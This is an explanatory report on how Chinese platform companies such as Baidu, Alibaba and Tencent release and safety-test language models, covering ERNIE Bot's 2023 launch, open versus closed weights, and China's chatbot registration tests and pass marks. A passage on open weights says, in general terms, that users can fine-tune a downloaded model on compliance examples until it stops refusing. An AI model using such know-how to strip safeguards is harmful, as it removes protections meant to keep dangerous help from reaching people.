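# How Chinese platform companies release and safety-test their large language models under competition

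## The companies, their models and the two meanings of safety

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Further training enables them to answer questions and carry out tasks. The best known runs behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. China's big internet companies, above all Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, began to respond with their own chatbots in March 2023. They have competed ever since with one another, with younger Chinese firms and with American developers. Between 4 and 17 November 2026 alone, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent released a total of five models.

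The Chinese platform companies started from behind. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University issue brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes two shocks in the autumn of 2022. In October the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training large language models. ChatGPT appeared a month later, which led Chinese commentators to ask why the breakthrough had not happened in China.

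### The platform companies

Platform companies are firms that run large internet services, such as search, shopping, messaging or video, and also build language models. Baidu earns most of its money from search advertising and cloud computing (renting out computers and software over the internet). Alibaba's main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing. Tencent (2025) describes its business as messaging (Weixin, known abroad as WeChat, and QQ), advertising, financial technology and services to businesses. It is also a very large video game publisher. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and sells advertising on both.

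Huawei fits the label "platform company" least well, since it mostly sells telecommunications equipment, phones and other hardware. But it also runs a cloud business and makes the Ascend chips on which it trains its own models. Xiaomi (phones, appliances, cars) and Meituan (food delivery) entered the field later. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared the arrival of such newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all starting to build language models from scratch.

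Tencent has shortened the name of its Hunyuan model family to Hy. ByteDance uses the name Seed for its research team and models, and Doubao for both its chat app and the models it sells to customers.

| Company | Main sources of income | Model family | Chatbot or assistant | Flagship, and how others can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search advertising, cloud | ERNIE | ERNIE Bot | ERNIE 5.0 (January 2026), launched without weights; the newer, smaller ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview (November 2026), weights promised |
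| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen4-Max (November 2026), closed |
| Tencent | Games, advertising, payments, cloud | Hunyuan, now Hy | Yuanbao | Hy4 (November 2026), open weights |
| ByteDance | Advertising on Douyin and TikTok | Seed, Doubao | Doubao | Doubao 2.1 Pro (June 2026), through ByteDance's own services |
| Huawei | Network equipment, phones, cloud | Pangu | Xiaoyi | openPangu-2.0-Pro (July 2026), open weights |
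| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances, cars | MiMo | Xiao Ai | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September 2026), open weights |
| Meituan | Food delivery and local services | LongCat | LongCat | LongCat-Flash-Chat (2025), open weights |

Some of these entries are more recent than others. The Doubao entry comes from Chinaz's daily news digest, *AI日报*, which reported in June 2026 that the app's paid edition had moved to Doubao 2.1 Pro. Meituan's model comes from a December 2025 ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reprint, and Meituan may well have a newer one. SiliconANGLE covered Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 series in a September 2026 article, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

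Companies earn money from their models partly through the cloud, where business customers pay for each token (a word or a piece of one) they send to a model or get back from it. *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026) puts ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, at 49.5% of the Chinese market for models sold this way, with 180 trillion tokens a day. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.92 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

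Chatbots for the public work differently, because a platform can use them to bring people to its other services and can pay people to use them. In February 2026 Alibaba announced that it was spending three billion yuan on coupons for buying food and drink inside the Qwen app. The app's daily users rose from 7 million to 58 million, still 23 million fewer than Doubao's, according to The Straits Times' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’*.

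### The start-ups, and who owns part of them

The platforms' most difficult competitors at home are much smaller companies. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 in January 2025 whose performance and low cost shocked investors around the world. The chip maker Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues also list six start-ups nicknamed "tigers": Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. The platforms most often compare their own models with Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power, so each concentrates on a single flagship model, whereas a company like Alibaba can maintain a family of models in many sizes.

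Some platforms own shares in their rivals. Alibaba bought a stake in Moonshot in early 2024, but when it launched Qwen4-Max it claimed better coding scores than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. When a start-up does well, a platform that has invested in it loses customers but gains as a shareholder, so the platform has less interest in beating it than their competing products alone would suggest.

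### How a chatbot is made, and where safety comes in

**Pre-training** comes first and uses most of the data. The developer gathers text, cuts it into tokens and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the tokens that came next in the text a higher probability. Training minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens).

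On 5 November 2026 Baidu published the parameters of ERNIE 5.5 Flash as they stood when pre-training ended. According to *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Baidu trained the model on 33.5 trillion tokens, with particular effort on web pages, computer code and long documents. The model has 280 billion parameters but uses 14 billion of them, or 5%, for any one token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", saves computing power by sending each token through a few specialised parts of the network. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also use it. A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and its developer has not yet trained it to refuse requests.

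**Post-training** turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Huawei did both with openPangu-2.0-Pro, after pre-training it on about 34 trillion tokens. 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026) reported that Huawei ran reinforcement learning separately for several specialities and then merged the resulting skills into one model by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others.

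A company can also release a model before this stage is finished. Baidu released the first post-trained version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash on 11 November, six days after the raw model. IT之家's *百度文心发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview 模型，11 月 25 日前开源权重* reports that Baidu told users this was an intermediate version that might have weaknesses from insufficient training. Baidu was referring to the model's abilities, but developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests during this stage, so that training may also have been incomplete.

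**Deployment** puts the model into products. Tencent (2026) made Hy4 flash, a cheaper relative of its flagship, available in the Yuanbao chatbot, in QQ, in its office software and on its cloud on the day it announced the model. The announcement also reports two evaluations of usefulness, a set of typical office tasks and a blind comparison in which 85 employees judged the model on 259 tasks. It describes no safety evaluation, meaning a test of what harmful things a model can do or will do, though a company may not report one in a press release about a cheap model.

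A developer can add a safety measure at any of these points:

- Before pre-training it can filter the data, removing chosen material so that the model never learns a given skill. Tencent removed material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing when it trained Hy4, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. The difficulty is that people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge.
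- In post-training it can teach the model to refuse. Alibaba added protections of this sort against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of Qwen4-Max, as Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol* reported.
- Before deployment it can run safety evaluations, and delay the release or retrain the model if the results are bad.
- After deployment it can screen what users type and what the model returns, watch for abuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model.

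### Open weights and closed models

The last item on that list depends on who is running the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. "Open source" properly means releasing the training code and data as well as the weights. Huawei has done part of this by publishing the pre-training and post-training code for its openPangu-2.0 models, as TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reported. The Chinese term covers all of these open releases, as The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out, so a Chinese announcement of an "open-source" model may mean only that the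 weights are available.

Nobody can recall a downloaded model. The files work without any connection to the developer, who cannot switch them off and usually does not know who has them. Deleting the official download page stops some new downloads, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Input and output screening, monitoring and account closures all depend on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model has only the safeguards that training put into its weights. A user with modest equipment can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Filtering the training data is harder to get around, because the user has to supply the missing knowledge, but someone with the right material can try.

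A developer can fix a serious flaw in a closed model for all users the same day. Testing before release matters more for a model with open weights, because people may keep using the flawed version even after the developer publishes a better one. Openness also has benefits, since outside researchers can examine the model directly and a hospital or bank can run it without sending its data to anyone.

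The platforms have changed their minds more than once about whether to release their models' weights. Baidu's chief executive was among China's strongest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Seven months later it launched ERNIE 5.0 without weights or a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. Alibaba built the world's most downloaded family of open models, then kept Qwen 3.7 closed. In July 2026 it promised to open Qwen 3.8, but it later kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed while promising smaller open versions.

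Commercial reasons explain much of this. Open weights win users and the respect of other researchers, but closed models bring in more revenue. In The Strategist's article, technicians at Moonshot said that their research team wanted openness and their marketing team did not.

### Two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a company or ministry that promises AI *anquan* may mean either or both.

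The older meaning of safety in Chinese practice is content security, which means keeping a model's output within Chinese law and political limits. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes a national standard that lists 31 risks for developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a topic that undermines national unity. A chatbot that discussed it as ordinary history would presumably fail. Content security matters commercially because a company must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it.

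Frontier risk is severe harm from very capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the loss of human control over the system. For example, a model might find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write a working attack for anyone who asks. A chatbot that avoids every forbidden political topic could still do this. Developers filter data, train refusals and test models with long lists of hostile questions for both content security and frontier risk, so readers can learn little from a company's statement that it does these things unless they know what it was filtering or testing for.

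Observers disagree about how far the second meaning has entered Chinese practice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to reflect international concerns about very dangerous AI. Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project's 2025 analysis, thinks that Western readers see more agreement than there is, and that political control still comes first. The removal of hacking material from the training data of Hy4 and Qwen4-Max a year later supports Sheehan on one point, since it addresses a frontier risk. But Colville may still be right about which comes first, because content security remains a legal condition of launching a chatbot in China, and a company can meet it without filtering out hacking material.

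### What rivalry might change

Competition may affect when a company releases a model, how it tests the model beforehand and what safeguards it adds. The usual worry is that a company afraid of being overtaken will announce early, test briefly and leave the safeguards for later. Competition could also make companies more cautious. The Straits Times noted that Alibaba's new security measures for Qwen4-Max followed similar moves by Tencent and Moonshot. The companies may have been matching each other's precautions, or all three may have been reacting to the same series of alarming incidents.

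Release dates are easy to observe but hard to interpret. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on 14 February 2026, just before the Chinese New Year holiday and ahead of an expected model from DeepSeek, whose success during the previous year's holiday had caught ByteDance off guard. Reuters judged that ByteDance was probably trying to prevent a repeat. That is a reasonable guess, but even a company with no rivals would have good reason to launch that week, when hundreds of millions of people are at home with their phones.

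## Baidu's ERNIE Bot and the announcement of March 2023

Baidu was the first Chinese platform company to present an answer to ChatGPT. Robin Li, its co-founder and chief executive, explained on stage why he was launching a product he considered imperfect. This case therefore has better evidence than most, since outsiders can usually only guess at the reasons for a release date. According to Caixin's *China’s AI Charge Part 1* (2023), Li saw ChatGPT as a possible threat to China's AI industry and led the work himself.

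### From the first leak to the launch

Baidu's plan to release a chatbot leaked on 30 January 2023. *China's Baidu reportedly set to release its own ChatGPT-like service* (Sagan, 2023) reported that a source had told Reuters the chatbot would open in March, first as a separate app and later inside Baidu's search engine. Baidu declined to comment.

Baidu confirmed its plan for ERNIE Bot on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a chatbot and on the day Microsoft planned an AI announcement. Reuters' *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; stocks rally* (2023) reports that Baidu expected to complete internal testing in March. *Baidu Shares Jump Over 10% to Overbought Level Following ChatGPT-Like Bot Launch*, by the TMTPost journalist Li Dan (2023), reports that Baidu also told a Chinese financial news outlet the test could open earlier, "based on the pace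 of Google and Microsoft". This remark is the most direct evidence that Baidu was setting its schedule in response to competitors.

Investors welcomed the plan, and Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed up 15.6% at HK$162.90, according to *Baidu Nears 12-Month High After Revealing Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot* (Liu, 2023). Reuters put the rise at 15.3%. The company's American shares gained more than 12%, which added about $5.1 billion to its market value in a day.

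On 22 February Li promised financial analysts that Baidu would open ERNIE Bot to the public in March. Baidu was training the bot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers using people's judgements of them. When an analyst asked about competition from other internet companies, Li argued that the first company to launch gets more of this feedback and so improves ahead of everyone else (AlphaStreet, *Baidu Inc (BIDU) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023).

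A week before the announcement, hundreds of people at Baidu were working around the clock on the chatbot, but it still struggled with some basic functions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch*. The underlying model was still in training, and other teams had to lend staff and powerful chips, which Baidu could no longer buy because of American sanctions. Some employees said they had not had enough time to build a product that worked well, and some were selling their Baidu shares, as Semafor noted from the Journal's reporting.

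### The presentation of 16 March

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented ERNIE Bot in Beijing on the afternoon of 16 March. Feng and Pan (2023) reported in *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* that he spoke for about 30 minutes, showing slides and recordings, and did not use the bot live.

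The five recordings showed ERNIE Bot discussing the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, solving a mathematical problem, writing a company slogan, a newsletter, and a poem based on a Chinese idiom, and producing a poster and a video. New Atlas' *China's Baidu launches its "ERNIE Bot" AI early in response to GPT* first describes the video as astonishing because it took about ten seconds to make, but then notes that the system was joining stock footage to a narration, which Baidu's news services had been doing for years.

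Li himself asked why Baidu was launching the bot before it was perfect. His answer was "Because the market demands it," as translated in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023). In a longer quotation in New Atlas, he said that Baidu's own product lines were waiting for the technology and that its customers and partners were urging the company to launch. He added that user feedback would improve the model very quickly.

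Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% while Li was speaking and closed 6.4% down at HK$125.1, a loss of around $3 billion. Yu Yingbo, a fund manager, complained to Bloomberg that the demonstrations did not look spontaneous and that he had so far seen only PowerPoints. Part of the decline since February came before the presentation. The closing prices imply that the shares stood at about HK$141 before Baidu confirmed its plan and at about HK$134 on the eve of the event, so they had already lost all of February's gain.

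Baidu's shares regained some of their losses the next day. Investors had bought when the company promised a chatbot, sold after a thin demonstration, and bought again when customers showed interest and early users posted good reviews. That pattern gives a company reason to announce early but also to avoid showing a weak product.

Few people could try ERNIE Bot at first. Baidu (2023) opened it to users with invitation codes and let businesses apply to connect their software to the model through its programming interface. More than 30,000 businesses applied within two hours of the event. A spokesperson had said the day before that journalists could not test the bot yet, although New Atlas reported that Chinese media at the event received invitations.

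Baidu had scheduled another livestreamed launch for 27 March, for a business version of the bot. That morning it replaced the broadcast with a closed meeting for the first companies testing the product. Baptista reports in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* that Baidu said it wanted to prioritise the more than 120,000 companies that had applied. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 4.5%. The company then gave reporters more pre-recorded videos, in which the bot summarised financial statements and made slides. High demand is an odd reason to cancel a broadcast, since Baidu could have streamed the meeting. It may have wanted to avoid a repeat of 16 March, though nobody at the company said so.

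### What Baidu disclosed about training and safety

Baidu named six techniques in its press release. Two were supervised fine-tuning and the human-feedback method that Li had described to analysts. A third was retrieval augmentation, in which the system looks up relevant material, such as search results, and gives it to the model with the user's question. Knowledge enhancement supplies the model with facts from a structured database, and Li said on stage that Baidu's database held 550 billion. The company also listed prompt learning and dialogue augmentation without explaining either. Cui and She reported in *Baidu reveals its chatbot Ernit bot* that the training text came from web pages and searches that Baidu processes every day.

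The press release does not give the model's size or the amount of text Baidu trained it on, and it describes no safety evaluation. According to New Atlas, Li did not discuss safety on stage either. Baidu's human-feedback training may have included some safety work, since raters can mark down dangerous answers as well as useless ones, but the company did not disclose what it had asked its raters to look for.

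Baidu did test ERNIE Bot internally, and had been talking about this testing since early February. But the model was still in training a week before the launch, so Baidu had at most a few days to examine the version that its first users received. Tests of earlier versions would have been useful, but further training can change which requests a model refuses. By contrast, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it and spent that time making it safer, according to New Atlas' account of OpenAI's paper. The length of a testing period is not a measure of how good the tests were, but a few days is very little time to find a serious problem and retrain the model.

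### What reporters found when they tried it

Reuters had access to ERNIE Bot within days of the launch. Its reporter found that the bot had a good command of Chinese and could write poems in the style of the Tang dynasty within seconds. The bot also made factual errors, although Li had claimed on stage that the database of facts could guarantee basically correct answers.

ERNIE Bot avoided most political questions. Baptista (2023) asked it about President Xi Jinping, the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It answered some questions with a short account of Xi's education and official posts, but to most it replied that it had not yet learned how to answer. It suggested changing the subject more than a dozen times. It did the same with some questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, so the restrictions went beyond Chinese politics.

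ERNIE Bot was inconsistent about which political questions it would answer. In a side-by-side comparison with ChatGPT for Reuters, Baptista (2023) asked whether Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, was a good leader. ERNIE Bot said yes and praised his pragmatism, while ChatGPT said it had no personal opinions. ERNIE Bot declined to say which of Xi Jinping's policies had helped the economy, although it could have answered with praise.

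In *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot*, Feng noticed that ERNIE Bot normally allowed follow-up questions but told users to start a new conversation when a prompt contained names such as Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong. This looks more like a filter triggered by names than a model trained to handle sensitive subjects, although Baidu did not explain the mechanism. Feng also found that ERNIE Bot gave more current information than ChatGPT, whose data ended in 2021.

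Baidu had therefore done substantial work on content security before it gave anyone access to ERNIE Bot, though it published nothing about that work. Reporters asked the bot about politicians and poems, and its answers do not show whether Baidu had also done anything about frontier risks.

### Did competition bring the announcement forward?

The argument that Baidu would have launched ERNIE Bot later without rivals rests on three claims: Baidu knew that rivals were about to launch, it believed that the first company to launch would gain an advantage, and it launched even though its own product was not ready.

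Baidu knew what its rivals were doing. It had mentioned Google and Microsoft by name when discussing the date of its test, and Forkast reported in February that Alibaba and the games company NetEase were developing similar systems in China. Li had also told analysts that he expected an advantage from moving first. ETCentric's *Baidu Rushes Ernie Launch to Meet China’s Chatbot Demand* quotes The Wall Street Journal, which called the launch a calculated gamble to get ahead of Chinese competitors. The advantage did not last long, since chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot soon became more popular, according to Fortune (2025), but Li's expectation could still have affected the launch date.

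That the product was unfinished is hard to dispute, because Li said so in public and his employees said so in private.

The conclusion is harder to establish, because nobody outside Baidu knows when it would have launched without rivals. March was already the planned month when the story leaked on 30 January, a week before Google announced its chatbot, so Google's announcement cannot have produced that date. Baidu had said it might open the test early, but it kept to March. New Atlas wrote that Li had admitted to launching ahead of schedule, but the remarks it quoted do not mention a schedule. A more likely account is that the success of ChatGPT led Baidu to choose an ambitious deadline, and that after a public promise and a 15% jump in the share price it was unwilling to miss it. On this account, competition led Baidu to launch early for the state of the product, but still on schedule.

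Li's own explanation was customer demand, which is not quite the same as competition, since a company with no rivals might also hurry to serve impatient customers. But OpenAI did not officially offer its products in China, as Feng and Pan pointed out in *Chinese online search giant Baidu to launch its answer to ChatGPT*. Chinese businesses that wanted such a system therefore had to wait for a domestic one, and they would have kept waiting if Baidu had been the only company building one. Delay was dangerous for Baidu because Alibaba or another company might have reached those customers first.

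The same events can be read more favourably. Baidu announced a product but let only a small number of people use it, as a company would if it wanted to find faults before they did much harm. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a staged release a week before the event, so Baidu did not improvise the restriction after its shares fell. However, Baidu never presented the invitation codes as a safety measure. It spoke of collecting feedback and admitting more users soon. Chips were also scarce, and Baidu, which had to borrow them from other teams, may have been unable to serve everyone at once. Inquirer's *China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023) reported that Baidu streamed the event on nine platforms, including Twitter and YouTube, which China blocks. Caution does not explain that publicity, since Baidu could have tested the bot quietly with a few thousand users.

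Regulation better explains the limited access. In late February, officials told large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms and to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in The Business Post's *China tells big tech cos not to offer ChatGPT services* (2023). Georgetown Security Studies Review dates the instruction to 22 February, the day Li promised to open ERNIE Bot to the public. Three weeks later, the public could only apply for an invitation. The instruction would also have given Baidu a strong reason to block political questions. There were no formal rules yet. On 11 April, almost four weeks after the launch, the internet regulator published a draft that would require companies to undergo a security evaluation before offering such services, Fortune (2023) reported.

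None of this gave Baidu a reason to hold its event in March, and an obligation to report to regulators first would, if anything, have been a reason to wait. So competition probably mainly affected the announcement, while regulation, scarce chips and the state of the product limited how many people could use the bot. The general public had to wait until 31 August 2023.

### Google's Bard

Google had introduced its chatbot, Bard, in much the same way a month earlier. It announced Bard on 6 February with a pre-recorded demonstration and gave it to a small group of trusted testers before opening it more widely. The announcement material contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value.

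Sources disagree on whether Google and Microsoft demonstrated their bots live. Semafor contrasted Baidu with the two American companies, whose bots it said had made mistakes during live demonstrations, whereas Feng and Pan wrote that all three companies had avoided live demonstrations. Feng and Pan's account better fits the mistake that cost Google so much, since Taylor traced it to Bard's first advertisement. Google had time to check the bot's answer before publishing the advertisement.

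Baidu's recordings, restricted access and apologies for an imperfect product were not unique to China. *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023) describes an Associated Press trial in late March in which Bard also produced errors and a warning that it was not perfect. Google and Baidu both earned much of their money from search, which chatbots threatened to replace, and both were responding to ChatGPT. The instruction to report to regulators before launching and the American limits on buying chips were particular to China.

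Semafor suggested that Baidu might have chosen recordings because it had seen the damage a wrong answer could do, or because the bot was not good enough to show live. Both could be true, and Li's later behaviour gives some support to each. Fortune (2023) reported that when he introduced ERNIE 4.0 in Beijing on 17 October 2023, he had it answer questions and solve puzzles live.

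## Registration and safety testing before public release

China's first law specifically for chatbots took effect in August 2023, five months after Baidu presented ERNIE Bot. Before opening a chatbot to the public, a platform company now has to test the model and register the chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company cannot legally skip this test to launch ahead of a rival, though it can cut short its other safety work.

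### Whom the rule binds

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other state bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. Tencent, for example, can train a model, publish a paper about it and let its own staff use the model without registering anything. The measures also do not cover chatbots offered only to users abroad.

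The duty to undergo a safety assessment is narrower still, because Article 17 applies it only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older Chinese internet rules and refers to services that can shape what people think or bring them together to act. A general chatbot with millions of users plainly qualifies, but a program that summarises a factory's maintenance records probably does not.

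The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter in several ways:

- It covered the development of generative AI products as well as their use, and it required a safety assessment of every service for the public.
- It required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text asks companies to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable.
- When a model produced forbidden content, the company would have had three months to retrain it so that it did not do so again. The final text still requires retraining but sets no deadline.
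- It required companies to check users' real identities, and it set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final text drops the identity check and leaves penalties mostly to existing laws.

No developer could have met the accuracy requirement, because none can guarantee that everything a language model writes is true. Baidu would have violated it within a week of launching ERNIE Bot. The exemption for development matters more for competition, because it lets companies train and compare models as fast as they like and deal with the regulator only when they want to offer a service to the public.

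### How a company registers a chatbot

The Interim Measures mention a safety assessment and an older procedure for filing algorithms, but do not set out the registration procedure in detail. The CAC developed that procedure later with help from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets out the tests a company should carry out before filing. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures.

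**The company assesses itself**, using its own staff or an outside agency. It marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and provides evidence. If the company uses its own staff, its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal assessment must sign the report. One person may sign in two of these roles. The signatures make it harder for managers to blame a junior engineer later.

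The company files the assessment report with the CAC's office in its province, together with an application form, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.

**The regulator tests the model.** The company gives officials access to the model, and they ask it their own questions. The provincial office reviews the application before sending it to the CAC in Beijing. This stage is the hardest for outsiders to judge because the CAC does not publish its questions or the results.

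The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether to register each service. It adds the services it approves to a public list and gives each one a number, which apps that use the model must display. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision, so a company cannot be sure of its launch date when it files.

The registration procedure, *bei'an* ("putting on record"), works like a licence in practice because the company has to wait for an answer. But TC260's document does not make every requirement absolute. A company that fails one can explain how it achieves the same effect by other means, or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. The report then lists the company as "partially" meeting the requirements, and the CAC decides whether that is enough.

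A smaller company can avoid most of this work by building its product on a model that another company has already registered. It then needs only a simpler local registration. In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies that used someone else's model to choose a registered one. This gave Baidu, Alibaba and other early registrants a commercial advantage, because they could start selling to those companies straight away.

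### The tests and their pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed the 2024 document and took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" means the standard is recommended, so it is not compulsory in itself. But according to its introduction, it supports registration and testing, so a company that wants its chatbot on the CAC's list has little reason to ignore it.

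Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of individuals, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical advice. The main numerical tests are also the same:

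| What the company checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | None | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
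| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A company checks its training data first. It samples a website or dataset before collecting from it, and does not collect if more than 5% of the material contains any of the first 29 risks. It samples again after collection, filters what remains and then checks the result. For ERNIE 5.5 Flash, checking a tenth of the data by software would mean checking more than three trillion tokens. The software relies partly on a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company should update every week.

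The company then writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, and updates them at least once a month. At least 50 must cover each risk concerning socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 must cover each of the other risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, including 850 on values or discrimination, and the company can choose the subjects of the rest.

For the main test, the company draws 1,000 questions from this bank, and people judge whether each answer contains any of the 31 risks. The company also tests answers with keyword searches and classification models, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. Under the 2024 document, these two methods use separate samples. The 2025 standard combines them into one technical check.

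The test also limits refusals, because a company could otherwise pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive. The company must write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model can refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300. The company therefore has to teach its model to give acceptable answers, which is harder than blocking names. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever Chinese politics came up, as ERNIE Bot often did in March 2023, would risk failing.

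Some requirements continue after the launch. Under the 2024 document, companies had to take measures such as suspending a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company sets its own limit and must disclose it to users. Both documents require a procedure for new in-house safety assessments after important updates. A registered chatbot may receive several new models in a year, and the standard relies on the company's own testing for those updates.

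### What a score of 92% shows

Suppose 920 of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable, a score of 92%. Another sample of questions would give a slightly different score. The usual formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of acceptable answers and *n* the number of questions. With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 1,000, the interval is about 90.3% to 93.7%. All of it lies above the 90% threshold, so the result is fairly good evidence that the model would meet the threshold on a much larger set of similar questions.

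A company needs only 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to meet the 90% threshold, because the rule applies the threshold to the score itself. It would need 918 for the lower end of the confidence interval to rise above 90%. A model that would give acceptable answers to 89% of such questions in the long run has about a one in six chance of scoring 900 or more. If a company drew five separate samples and reported the best, the chance would rise to about 60%. The 2024 document does not limit the number of attempts, but the regulator's own testing gives companies a reason not to rely on luck.

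The choice of questions is a bigger weakness than the sampling. The company writes the questions, and the interval only describes how the model would do on similar ones, so an easy bank produces a high score. The threshold also applies to the average across all risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on incitement to separatism, a model that failed all 50 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The CAC would presumably notice that failure in its own tests, but it might be less likely to notice a model that failed all 20 questions about privacy.

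Even if measured perfectly, a 90% threshold allows one in ten answers to risky questions to be unacceptable. That may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about people from another province, but it would be a poor standard for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because a single complete answer may be enough.

### The first approvals

The first group of companies received clearance on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone that day. The group also included ByteDance, with Doubao; SenseTime, an AI company best known for facial recognition; and several start-ups, including Baichuan and Zhipu. Alibaba had to wait until 13 September. Tencent presented its Hunyuan model on 7 September and announced about a week later that it had clearance and would open the model gradually.

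| Company | First presentation or test | Opening to the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 16 March 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 168 days |
| Alibaba | 11 April 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 155 days |
| ByteDance | Mid-August 2023 (limited test) | 31 August 2023 | About two weeks |
| Tencent | 7 September 2023 | From 15 September 2023 | About 8 days |

These delays do not measure how long the regulator took. Baidu had waited 152 days when the Interim Measures took effect, and during that time it was also improving an unfinished product and had a limited supply of chips. Tencent's delay is short because it presented its model late, when the model may already have been close to clearance. The companies' filing dates would be a better starting point, but neither the companies nor the CAC published them.

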